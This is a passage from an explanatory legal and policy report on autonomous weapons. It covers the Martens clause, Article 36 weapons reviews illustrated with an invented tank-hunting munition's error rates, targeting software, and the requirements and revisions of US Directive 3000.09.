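Someone who thinks the clause already bans killing by machines would argue that no treaty deals with machines that choose whom to kill, and that humanity requires a person to make that choice. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection would apply even if the machine never hit a civilian. The ICRC made a similar distinction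 in Geneva in 2019, listing the loss of human agency and the diffusion of moral responsibility separately from soldiers' loss of the ability to make the judgments IHL requires.

Statements by the leaders of the UN and the ICRC also provide some evidence about public conscience. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". In August 2026, he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

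Opponents can reply that treaties already cover autonomous weapons, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. They can also question whether the Martens clause bans anything by itself. The International Court of Justice discussed the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but could not conclude that international law forbade their use in every circumstance. Public conscience is also hard to measure when governments disagree. The moral argument is open to question too, because an artillery crew may kill soldiers it never sees, and this does not obviously respect their dignity more than selection by a program does. One possible answer is that a person at least chose where the shell would land.

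In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people as one of several rules "additional and complementary to existing IHL". It thinks almost any realistic use against people would risk breaking existing law, because a program is unlikely to recognise every sign of surrender or injury. The ICRC does not base its proposal on the Martens clause, and it left the clause and the ethical objections outside the scope of its position paper. If the clause already banned these weapons, the new rule would add little except clarity.

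States or a court could settle how much legal force the clause has, but they would still have to decide what humanity requires. A weapons reviewer has no authority to decide that for everyone.

### The scattered tanks

The brigade's drone swarm described earlier, whose target tanks scattered before it arrived, raises all of these questions in a single operation.

Whether the swarm still counts as semi-autonomous depends on whether the scattered tanks are still the "specific target group" the operator selected. That is a question of interpreting Pentagon policy, not IHL, so the Pentagon can answer it alone. Directive 3000.09 already limits the search. The passage reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons* requires the system to finish within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input. If the brigade's commander meant to strike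 one field, the swarm has to do one or the other at the edge of it. Being sure of finding every tank could require a far larger search. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the swarm would have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres.

Testing can show how often the drones recognise a tank under trees and how often they mistake a tractor for one. It can also show whether they can identify tanks from the original formation, which is probably harder. IHL does not generally require that identification, because an enemy tank is ordinarily a lawful target wherever it came from. When in doubt, American forces have a legal duty to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Before a drone can act on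 that presumption, people have to set the confidence level its software must reach.

The drones may also influence one another in unplanned ways. The ICRC considers that complex swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature, because a commander could not reasonably anticipate their effects. Engineers can measure how much a swarm's behaviour varies, but states would have to agree on how much variation makes a swarm unlawful.

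The brigade estimated the danger to civilians when the tanks were in formation. If the tanks have since moved among houses, that estimate may be badly wrong. The ICRC would ask whether the commander had allowed for reasonably foreseeable changes, and it is easy to foresee that tanks will move to cover. The United States would judge the decision on the information available at the time. A commander who knew there was a village nearby and ignored it would have trouble defending the decision under either approach.

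Just Security notes that if a drone then destroys a farmer's tractor, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target. Direct criminal liability would depend heavily on what that commander knew about the swarm's tendency to misidentify vehicles, so the test reports might become the main evidence.

The moral question is most acute when a tank's crew gets out. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. Under the ban, a drone could strike a tank with its crew inside but could not pursue the same crew on foot. A test could establish whether the software follows this rule, but not whether the rule is morally right.

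### Does existing law already answer everything?

Some lawyers think the rules are settled but hard to apply. In *Out of the Loop*, an influential 2013 article, the military-law scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that states have already balanced military necessity against humanity, and that lawyers should ask whether autonomous weapons comply with the resulting rules. The United States called existing international humanitarian law a "comprehensive framework" in 2019 and took much the same position in a 2024 submission to the UN.

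There are good arguments that autonomous weapons don't need a new treaty. The rule of distinction applied to cruise missiles without one. Commanders disagree about proportionality even when a pilot drops the bomb, but few people conclude that there is no law on bombing. A new treaty could also do harm if it banned a weapon that later proved to spare more civilians than the alternatives.

The ICRC accepts part of the argument. It regards the existing rules as technology-neutral and strict, and thinks a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of the limits it recommends. But it replies that IHL "does not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. The dispute over how to count the swarm's strikes suggests that two honest readers can apply the same rule to the same case and reach different results.

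*Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), introduces 43 combat scenarios for exploring such differences, each with detailed legal questions and, deliberately, no answers. The *Scenario Compendium* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) suggests that states use the scenarios to compare their interpretations and find where they diverge. States would have less need to compare if they already agreed, though the omission of answers does not prove that none exist. The United States itself, in its 2024 submission, urged states to spell out how IHL applies to these weapons, and it has proposed draft articles with several other governments.

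In 2009 the Air Force made lethal autonomy wait until leaders had resolved legal and ethical questions. If existing law is complete, they had no legal question of principle left to resolve and only had to apply the law to each weapon and each use. A complete body of law would still not have answered the ethical questions.

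## How does an Article 36 weapons review work, and can it handle autonomy?

Even if the existing law of war is complete, someone still has to apply it to each new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that wants a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this assessment a weapons review.

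An Article 36 review provides much of what the Air Force's 2009 plan lacked. Someone appointed by the state decides whether the armed force can use the weapon lawfully, and the weapon should stay out of service until that person has finished the review. The state sets almost all the other rules itself.

### When the duty arises and what Article 36 leaves out

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that the review should become more thorough as a project advances. A light review is enough for an early study, including research the state pays a company or university to do, but development needs a closer one. The last review, before the weapon enters service, can be short if the earlier ones went well. Starting early lets lawyers get a design changed before the government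 has paid for a finished weapon that it would have to write off.

A state that buys a weapon abroad must also review it. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006) warns buyers not to rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's review. The selling state may have joined fewer treaties than the buyer, or may have assumed a different use for the weapon.

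Article 36 does not create an outside body to check a state's review. Some governments proposed an international mechanism when they were drafting the protocol in the 1970s, but few others supported it, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). (The Lieber Institute is a centre for the law of war at West Point, the US military academy.) Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews, and governments usually keep them secret for national security reasons. Buchan notes that this secrecy makes outsiders doubt whether some states do the reviews rigorously, or at all.

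There is no set procedure either. A state can use a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. According to the ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, the parties to the Geneva Conventions declared at a Red Cross conference in 2003 that reviews should be "rigorous and multidisciplinary". They did not agree on what that involves. In 2015, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found no established standards for reviews.

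### A review step by step

The ICRC's guide is the usual reference, though no state has to follow it. Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a small drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them by itself.

The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies. A drone with a warhead is plainly a weapon. It counts as new if the armed force has never used it or if a modification has changed its function.

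The reviewer then collects evidence about how the drone works, how it performed in tests, what injuries it causes and what it does to the environment. For this drone, the important facts would include what its sensors measure and how often its software confuses one vehicle with another. Few lawyers can judge such evidence alone, so Lawand advised states to involve military, medical, technical and environmental experts.

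Once the reviewer has the evidence, they look for a specific ban or restriction that binds the state, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty in force deals with autonomous weapons as a class, so a drone with an ordinary explosive charge will probably pass. But if it can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle, the reviewer should check the rules on mines.

The reviewer next applies the general rules that a weapon must not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering and must not be indiscriminate. The warhead of a tank-hunting drone is unlikely to raise new problems, so most of the difficulty is in determining whether users can direct the drone at tanks. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, because any rifle can be misused and would otherwise fail the review.

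The ICRC's guide also includes the Martens clause, the provision on humanity and public conscience discussed earlier. Buchan disagrees with treating the clause as a separate test for weapons and thinks reviewers should use it only to interpret other rules. The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. Buchan adds that Article 36 does not require an ethical review, so a state can comply with it fully without answering the ethical part of the Air Force's "legal and ethical questions".

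Finally, the reviewer approves the drone, rejects it, or approves it with conditions that should appear in commanders' rules of engagement or operating procedures. Goussac and Liivoja describe the result as legal advice to the official who decides on the purchase. In their view, the official should reject the weapon if the reviewer finds its expected use unlawful, whatever the arguments for it. If the finding is favourable, the official can still refuse the weapon on other grounds.

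### Why the United States reviews weapons anyway

The United States has not joined the protocol, and it told other governments in Geneva that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". But it reviewed weapons before the protocol existed. Two U.S. Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, explain the reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*: states have promised to respect the law of armed conflict and not to use unlawful weapons, and they can hardly keep those promises without finding out which weapons are unlawful.

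The main American rule, Directive 2311.01 on the Pentagon's law of war programme, requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The U.S. Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list of directives, still showed the July 2020 version in August 2026. An acquisition directive requires an authorised attorney to do the review. The U.S. Department of Defense told SIPRI that its policy does not prescribe a particular formal procedure, so the services have their own regulations. Under Army Regulation 27-53, the Army's National Security Law Division normally reviews a weapon on behalf of the Army's top lawyer before soldiers receive it.

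American reviewers ask three questions, according to McKee and Colclough: whether the weapon's designers meant it to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider restrictions on its use and examine how the military proposes to use it. They may also recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. Some autonomous weapons must also pass the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

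These questions resemble the steps in the ICRC's guide, but the American duty covers only weapons and weapon systems, whereas Article 36 also covers other means and methods of warfare. The American duty is also easier to change because it rests on departmental policy, and the Pentagon could narrow its reviews without breaching Article 36.

The ICRC maintains that the duty to review new weapons also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has joined and which obliges states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not while scientists are still studying it, and that the duty covers only IHL, not the rest of international law. That seems about right, because a government that issued a weapon without checking it would be doing little to ensure respect for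 the law, but the wording is too general to easily support a rule about early research.

### How many states review their weapons

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The count of reviewing countries comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 Australian article, and Buchan still relied on it in 2026. It includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties, so less than about 11% of the states required to conduct reviews are known to do so.

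Other figures are consistent with this. Fourteen states took part in a 2015 forum on weapons reviews, according to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). SIPRI managed to describe the procedures of nine countries in its 2017 compendium: the United States, Britain, New Zealand and six in continental Europe.

Some governments may have review procedures that are not publicly known, and a country that buys a few rifles every decade has little to review. But a country with no procedure could still buy an armed drone that picks its own targets, and many buyers may have little more than the seller's claims to rely on.

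### An invented munition

Autonomy makes a review harder because more of the result depends on where the weapon is used. In an invented example, a munition recognises 95% of the tanks it sees and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The brigade launches enough of these munitions to hit everything they classify as a tank, and they examine every vehicle in the area once.

| | 10 tanks and 90 civilian vehicles | 1 tank and 99 civilian vehicles |
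|---|---|---|
| Tanks hit, on average | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Civilian vehicles hit, on average | 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 | 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 |
| Share of engagements that hit civilians | 1.8 ÷ 11.3 = about 16% | 1.98 ÷ 2.93 = about 68% |

The munition is equally accurate in both areas and hits almost the same number of civilian vehicles, roughly two. The civilian share of its hits rises from 16% to 68% because the second area has far fewer tanks, so the brigade does about the same harm for about a tenth of the military gain. To get back to 16% in the second area, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.18%.

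A reviewer could conclude that the munition does not attack indiscriminately, since it is nearly 50 times as likely to attack a given tank as a given civilian vehicle. The reviewer could also decide that its danger cannot be judged from its test scores alone, and limit its use to places where tanks are common. If half the vehicles in an area were tanks, only about 2% of the munition's attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

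The reviewer could not conclude that an attack in the first area is lawful or that every attack in the second is unlawful. IHL sets no maximum percentage. A proportionality judgment would depend on how many people were in the civilian vehicles and how much the tanks mattered that day, neither of which is in the test report. The rule on precautions would also require the commander to ask whether another feasible weapon would do less harm, which the report does not cover either.

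The reviewer's reading of the law may determine whether the munition counts as indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. If the ministry expects to use the munition on busy roads, a reviewer who applies that test may have to reject it or insist on a narrower role. The United States asks whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. A reviewer who applies that test would probably approve a munition that works well against armoured columns, then restrict its use on busy roads. Both reviewers could well end up imposing similar conditions on its use.

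In either case, a lot depends on who describes the expected use. If the officials who want the munition describe it as a weapon for open desert, it may pass easily. That is legitimate as long as the commander who receives it knows the approval was for open desert. Experts at a 2023 meeting on reviews, whose report Buchan cites, stressed that users and their legal advisers need to understand the conditions under which the reviewer assessed the weapon.

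### How far can a reviewer trust the tests?

The 2% error rate is an estimate. If the testers showed the munition 100 civilian vehicles and it mistook two of them for tanks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 7%. In the area with ten tanks, the share of engagements that hit civilians would then be between about 2% and 40%. Testing more vehicles would narrow the range, but only for vehicles and conditions like those in the tests.

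The errors may also be concentrated in one type of vehicle. An average error rate of 2% could mean that the software occasionally misidentifies every type, or that it nearly always mistakes one kind of tracked harvester for a tank. In the second case, the munition would be fairly safe to use in a city but very dangerous on farmland at harvest time. A reviewer therefore needs the error rate for each type of vehicle as well as the average.

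Battlefields add problems that a test range may not have. Buchan lists incomplete, artificial or biased training data, and enemies who tamper with the software or change how objects look. An enemy might, for example, alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja add that the companies that build these systems own much of the performance data, and that contracts or trade secrets may stop a government's lawyers from seeing it.

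Developers also cannot always explain why a neural network classified an object as it did. Buchan's worry that good test results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement" is a bit too strong, because thousands of successful trials in varied conditions are not luck, even if nobody can explain them. But an explanation helps predict what will happen in untested conditions. Without one, the reviewer has less reason to approve the munition for use in snow if all the trials took place in summer.

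Buchan's main remedy is to make the review useful to commanders as well as the ministry. He imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but badly otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in those conditions. Australia already lets its reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations for its use. If experts cannot show that a system is predictable enough, Buchan thinks the reviewer should restrict it to defence or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If even those limits are inadequate, the reviewer should refuse to approve the system.

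Such conditions work best when a commander can check them and they stay true. Nobody can easily verify that at least a tenth of the vehicles on a road will be tanks three hours from now. A limit on time or area is easier to obey because engineers can build it into the munition. It also indirectly limits how much the traffic can change before an attack.

### When does an update make a new weapon?

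At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Engineers could retrain the software within hours. McKee and Colclough, who describe the exercise, ask whether the retrained weapon would need another review.

Suppose the update restores the invented munition's ability to recognise 95% of tanks but also makes it mistake lorries loaded with tyres for tanks, raising its error rate for civilian vehicles from 2% to 4%. In the area with ten tanks, the share of engagements that hit civilians would increase from 16% to about 27%. The munition's purpose would be the same, and the engineers might regard the update as a repair.

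Under the Army's regulation, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. In this example, the question is whether a change from 16% to 27% is substantial. Britain, by contrast, reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Buchan requires a new review only after a material change, such as altering software that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. The ICRC wants a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets.

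Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require continuous review because it applies only to new weapons. His is the better reading of the text, but Australia's approach works better for software that changes every month, because somebody has to keep checking to notice when a change is material. A state could combine the two approaches by testing the weapon after each update and starting a full review only when the results change.

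McKee and Colclough are more concerned about delay. They argue that the Army's central office cannot keep up with innovation at the pace seen in Ukraine. They propose letting a unit's own legal adviser do a preliminary review and send it up for final approval. Another proposal is for headquarters to review the basic system and the regional command to review later modifications. They also suggest a faster board at headquarters, with AI helping to decide which cases are urgent.

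Buchan doubts that lawyers near the front will have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or experts to help them. Their independence is also a problem, because they advise the commander who wants the weapon working by morning. The proposal to divide the work between headquarters and the regional command best answers these objections, provided headquarters sets the limits beforehand. For the invented munition, headquarters could require a standard test after every update and cancel the approval if the munition mistook more than 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Engineers could run that test in hours, and lawyers would only have to examine the updates that failed.

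An Article 36 review cannot cover changes that a weapon makes by learning during an attack, because nobody can review them before the weapon acts on them. An armed force can avoid this problem by locking the software before launch and retraining it only between missions. The ICRC considers a weapon potentially indiscriminate by nature if its functioning changes after activation.

### Software that chooses targets but fires nothing

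A reviewer may never see some of the most important targeting software. During its war with Hamas, Israel has used Lavender to mark suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, Gospel to suggest buildings, and Where's Daddy? to track people to their homes. According to reports cited by Buchan, people examine the suggestions and make the final decisions. These programs are not autonomous weapons under the definition used so far, and the bomb a jet uses in the attack may have passed its review years earlier.

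Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan adopts a definition from McClelland's *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003), under which means include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan therefore counts all three Israeli programs as means of warfare, because they help people find targets. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count.

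The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether the software is part of one matters more there. The Netherlands and Switzerland consider a targeting sensor part of a missile system if a state buys and installs it as part of that system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain links detecting a rocket to shooting it down. A program that sends a list of names to an analyst is harder to classify. Israel is not bound by Article 36, but it told a 2016 CCW meeting that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare.

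If an armed force builds target-selection software into a drone, lawyers will review the two together, but a narrow procedure may miss the same software if it runs on a desk computer and an officer approves each suggestion. This creates an awkward incentive to keep the software separate from the weapon. The officer's approval is a safeguard, but not if there are hundreds of suggestions and only a few seconds to check each one.

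One remedy is the legal scholar Damian Copeland's "functional approach", which Goussac and Liivoja support. Reviewers ask what a system does, whether international law regulates that function, and whether the system can perform it lawfully, rather than whether it is a weapon. Buchan would have the reviewer of Where's Daddy? warn commanders that attacking people at home risks excessive harm to civilians, and require a careful estimate before each strike. The reviewer would also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition.

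The obvious objection is the workload for lawyers. Almost every military program affects an attack somehow, and reviewing weather forecasting programs would leave less time for reviewing drones. Buchan would limit review to programs that provide information used in targeting. This helps but does not settle every case, since a map can also help someone choose a target.

The functional approach also changes which rules a reviewer considers. Traditional reviews concentrate on rules that ban or restrict the weapon itself. Goussac and Liivoja argue that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions may also be relevant when reviewing military AI. This makes sense for autonomous weapons because engineers make some targeting decisions in advance and build them into the software, such as what counts as a tank and the level of certainty required before the weapon fires. A commander in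 the field may be unable to inspect those settings, so the reviewer has to check them, though the commander still has to judge each attack.

### Could national reviews replace common rules?

Governments that prefer national reviews to a new treaty have some good arguments. A reviewer can examine an actual weapon and its test results, while a treaty has to use general words for weapons that do not exist yet. Reviews can also start without waiting for a consensus in Geneva. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed good practices there in 2022, and France has recommended that states exchange information on their procedures. Goussac and Liivoja think that openness about procedures would build confidence even if the results stayed secret.

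The ICRC replies that reviews are essential but cannot replace international limits. Few states are known to conduct them, which training and money could improve. A deeper problem is that reviewers apply their own government's interpretation of the law. If their governments disagree about whether to weigh civilian harm in total or strike by strike, the dispute described earlier, two reviewers could read the same test report on the invented munition and approve it for different missions. Sharing their procedures would not remove that difference, because both would have followed the procedure correctly.

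## What does US Directive 3000.09 require, and how has it been revised?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires some autonomous weapons to have the agreement of three senior Pentagon officials, as well as a lawyer's approval, before they enter service. The officials consider testing, training and human judgment as well as law. The department issued the directive on 21 November 2012, amended it in 2017 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 the President ordered another update, but no newer text appears to have become public by early December.

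### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper, according to which the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The Service adds that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, then let the weapon select the targets.

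This flexibility is there for a good reason. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to react, and having to approve each shot could get them killed. The same requirement would be easy to meet for a drone that circles over a road for an hour. But officials cannot tell from the text alone whether a design fails to meet the directive. One official might be satisfied that a commander chose the drone's area and hours of operation, while another might want a person to confirm every vehicle as a target, and both readings would be consistent with the directive.

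Other clauses set a rough minimum that applies whatever level of human judgment officials think appropriate. A weapon must finish its engagements within limits of time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or request an operator's input before continuing. A weapon that roamed for an unlimited time over an unlimited area would break the directive. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and the controls must show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's.

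### Testing without a pass mark

The testing duties apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those that do not need senior approval. Engineers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and do the intended job, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for unintended or unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm they can quickly reprogram it with new data. Once a weapon is in service, its owners must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more tests.

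The directive does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", since the only way to eliminate the risk would be never to fire. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable. The text alone does not settle whether the hypothetical munition described earlier, which mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks, would pass.

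### Weapons that do not need senior approval

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

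The directive does cover four other kinds of weapon but exempts them from senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, provided that they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment only;
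- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

All of these still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying a weapon.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be very wide. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the news site Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it did not target humans. But tanks usually have people inside, and the directive does not specify how to treat a crewed tank.

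An operator must still be able to intervene, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon for a purpose outside its exemption without senior approval. A commander who sent armed drones towards an enemy column hoping for a fight would be stretching the meaning of "defending", though the text does not clearly forbid this.

### Two approvals and a waiver

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

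Formal development starts fairly late. In a major programme it begins at Milestone B, a decision point that comes after early research and prototypes, and in smaller programmes it begins after a preliminary design review. Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. A service can therefore work on an autonomous weapon for years before it asks for permission. But it cannot avoid the approval required before fielding by calling the weapon a prototype, because any operational use of a prototype counts as fielding.

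Before development, the officials check that the weapon's design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and makes failures less likely and less harmful. They also need to see test plans, plans for following the department's ethical principles on AI, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests and training that operators can exercise judgment and obey the law of war, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also need a completed full legal review.

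The directive requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the department buys or modifies, covering domestic and international law and the law of war in particular. The Pentagon's General Counsel helps to coordinate these reviews. The three officials must verify that a review is complete, but the checklist does not require them to verify that it found the weapon lawful. A separate clause fills most of that gap by requiring the services to support only weapons that are consistent with the law. The directive leaves lawyers to answer questions such as whether a judgment made before launch can satisfy the rule of proportionality.

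In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not extend to the human judgment rule, the general testing duties or the separate duty to hold a legal review. A weapon with a waiver should therefore still go through testing and a lawyer's assessment, but the senior officials would not have to check the results before soldiers used it. (Congress must receive notice of any waiver.)

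### Neither a ban nor a "human in the loop" rule

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor promises to keep a human in the loop, though people often describe it in those ways. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to another Breaking Defense article. The department also has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which it would not need if it had banned them. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text, and the weapons that need senior approval can by definition select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

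In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, wrongly suggested that existing policy required a human in any decision to use lethal force against another human. Breaking Defense also called this official policy at the time. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected both.

The Pentagon itself repeated the mistake in June 2026. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomy. "In the loop" normally means that a person selects the target, which the 2023 text does not require. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon and remains responsible for it, which would fit the directive. But a senator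 who took the statement in its usual sense might try to preserve a rule that does not exist.

### Three weapons classified

The Phalanx, the ship's close-in defence gun described earlier, is an autonomous weapon under the directive, and an operator-supervised one if the crew can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not need senior approval, because it defends a crewed ship against fast attacks and targets missiles, not people. The Navy would need senior approval to use it to hunt small boats near an enemy port, or to let it fire with nobody able to stop it.

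Suppose an officer selects a particular flotilla and an anti-ship missile decides which ship in it to hit. The missile is semi-autonomous and so needs no senior approval, because the directive gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group. This holds even if the missile finds the ships only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the chosen ships are in view when its seeker switches on. Even with such tactics, a neutral tanker could sail into view.

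If the officer instead sends the missile to a stretch of sea to hit any destroyer of a certain class, the missile is autonomous, because a class of ship is not a specific target group. A missile with settings for both uses needs senior approval even if crews almost always choose the flotilla setting.

When software assigns targets to drones, Directive 3000.09 classifies the drones by whether an operator selected the targets. If an officer has chosen 12 vehicles and the software only works out which drone attacks which vehicle, a person has selected every target and the drones are semi-autonomous. The same is true if the software suggests targets and an officer approves each one. But if the software finds vehicles in sensor data and sends drones to attack them without a person's approval, no operator has selected the targets, because an operator has to be a person. The drones would then be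 autonomous and would need senior approval unless they qualified for one of the defensive exemptions.

The directive would cover the drones even if it did not cover the software, because the drones would be attacking targets that no person had selected. A programme manager might argue that the software is exempt because it is not a weapon system, and this argument has some merit because the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary.

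Software that only helps staff officers plan strikes probably falls outside the directive. NOTUS reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it. That claim is too broad, because the 2023 text includes testing requirements for AI inside weapons, but it is fair for a tool that suggests targets for crewed aircraft to bomb.

### What changed in 2017 and 2023

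The Department of Defense described its 2017 amendments to the directive as administrative updates to titles and references, but it also deleted the expiry date. Under the 2012 text, the directive would have lapsed on 21 November 2022 unless officials had reissued it or certified it as current within five years.

The 2017 revision deleted the directive's expiry date. This may have prevented a gap, because the department did not reissue the directive until 65 days after that date. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a policy, but letting this directive expire would have ended the approval requirements without removing the weapons.

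The table compares the main clauses. The 2017 text matches the 2012 text on all of them except expiry.

| Clause | 2012 and 2017 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | November 2022 in the 2012 text; no date from 2017 | No date | Slightly tighter |
| "Human" before "operator" | Included | Dropped, but an operator is still a person | Neutral |
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
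| Retesting after changes | Each new operating state needs tests | Tests as the Pentagon's testing director requires | Slightly looser |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or model | Tighter |
| Defence of bases and crewed vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is at the base or on board | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network | Looser |
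| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior approval | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment | Looser |
| Armed drone that loses its link | Must not choose new targets if semi-autonomous | Clause dropped; any intended autonomous mode rules out the semi-autonomous exemption | Roughly neutral |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule | New approval if the change is substantial | Tighter |
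| Record of exemptions | None required | Officials must document why a weapon is exempt | Tighter |
| AI principles | None | Five principles apply | Tighter |
| Reviewers | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries at each stage and the vice chairman | Neutral |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | Exception dropped, but a separate duty to review remains | Looser |
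| Working group | None | Advises programmes and supports the reviewers | Neutral |

The change of reviewers came mostly from a reorganisation. In 2018 the department had split the job of its under secretary for acquisition in two, so it made one successor responsible for approval before development and the other for approval before fielding.

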